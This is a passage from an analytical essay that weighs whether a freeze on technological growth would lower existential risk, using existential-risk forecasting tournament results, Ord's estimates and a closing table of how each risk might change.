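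The definition of extinction probably makes a freeze look better than it should. *The Extinction Tournament* points out that people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive most nuclear wars and even the worst pandemics, while an AI might hunt down survivors. So AI, the main danger a freeze removes, makes up a large part of the extinction risk. The forecasts leave out permanent tyranny and unrecoverable collapse, which a freeze might make more likely. Ord's estimates include both and run about twenty years longer, which explains some of the gap between his 1 in 6 and the tournament's totals.

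### Who the forecasters were

The superforecasters earned their good records mostly on questions about politics and economics less than two years ahead. The organisers chose the experts from applicants after analysts reviewed their publications and work history. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that the experts who stayed were probably unusually open to strange ideas, and so more likely than their colleagues to believe in high risks.

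As Clancy describes the tournament, participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts. The organisers then merged groups of superforecasters with groups of experts, and finally showed everyone the other groups' arguments. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament. They could win prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so for the distant questions the organisers rewarded people who correctly predicted the other participants' answers.

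Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. Forecasters also disagreed far more than the medians suggest. According to a comment under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the middle 90% of the tournament's forecasts for extinction from AI ran from less than one in a million to 37%.

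The way the question is asked may also affect the estimates. When the organisers surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A staff member at the institute thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about probability, but the organisers had not tested this.

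### How accurate they have been

Answers are now known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts worked better than relying on individual forecasters.

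Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. They were too optimistic about clean technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

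Correcting both mistakes makes a freeze look somewhat better. If dangerous AI is closer than the forecasters thought, a freeze would avoid more risk this century, and if clean technology is improving more slowly, halting that improvement would lose less protection. The forecasters' answers support the point about AI. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1% if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, over four times their unconditional forecast. Under the same condition, the experts' forecast rose from 2% to 6%.

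The forecasters' track record is little help in choosing between high and low estimates of existential risk. People who did well on the 38 questions gave no higher or lower estimates than people who did badly. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates, but the superforecasters' advantage at this came from predicting each other. They are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may just have known each other's opinions.

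Newer surveys mostly cover AI alone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, experts and superforecasters thought it more likely than not that AI would cause a major harmful event by 2050. Harm on that scale falls far short of extinction, so the result can't replace the AI row in Rice's calculation. But respondents answered many of the questions assuming a particular speed of AI progress, which is a better way to study stagnation than starting with a real-world forecast and removing rows. Nobody seems to have asked forecasters about a world in which all growth had stopped.

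### When the rows depend on each other

Rice's method treats each row as a separate danger that a freeze either removes or leaves alone, so the total can only go down or stay the same. The method can't show that stagnation is dangerous, even if it is, because it leaves out the possibility that a freeze makes some of the remaining dangers worse.

Climate change shows how one danger can increase the risk from others. Ord's table gives only its direct risk, but in an interview recorded in Aird's database, Ord guessed that total risk over the century would fall by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points if climate change weren't an issue. Countries would have less to quarrel about, and people now working on climate change could work on other dangers. Stagnation might be a risk factor in the same way.

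Suppose every risk that the freeze didn't remove doubled. With Ord's numbers, the freeze would still lower the total risk over the next hundred years. Even if it did nothing about engineered pandemics or the "other" row, the total would rise from 5.6% to about 11%, still well below the 19% with growth. With the superforecasters' numbers, the freeze could increase the total risk. If it removed only the AI risk, doubling the rest would raise the total from 0.62% to 1.24%, more than the 1% they expect with growth. The experts' total would be 6%, the same as with growth.

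Some of the risks also overlap. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and nuclear war cover a century in which AI could worsen either danger or help prevent it, so removing AI should change those estimates too. His table lists AI only as a danger, so deleting that row doesn't account for any protection from AI that a freeze would remove.

A better calculation would re-estimate each risk for a frozen world. The table below is an attempt to do this in words. It compares continued growth with a freeze that begins in late 2026 and lasts for the whole period. The confidence ratings apply to the direction of each change, not its size.

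| Risk | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | Much lower | Much lower | Nobody builds a system that people can't control | High, if the freeze really stops AI research |
| Unforeseen technologies | Much lower | Much lower | Nobody invents them | High |
| Engineered pandemics | Lower | Unclear | Nobody discovers how to make worse pathogens, but existing skills spread and defences stop improving | Medium for a century, low after that |
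| Nuclear war | About the same | Unclear | The first decades may be more dangerous, but there are fewer destabilising weapons and rising powers later | Low |
| Climate change | Higher than with clean growth, lower than with dirty growth | Higher than with clean growth, about the same as with dirty growth | Some emissions are hard to remove with existing technology | Medium |
| Unrecoverable collapse | Slightly higher | Higher | Fuel and other resources run down, which makes recovery harder | Low |
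| Natural hazards | Almost unchanged | Slightly higher | The risk is very small, but defences stop improving | High |
| Totalitarian lock-in, if nobody has to enforce the freeze | Lower | Lower | No ruler gets AI that can replace disloyal people | Low |
| Totalitarian lock-in, if a world government enforces the freeze | Higher | Much higher | No free country remains to compete with the regime or show people an alternative | Medium |
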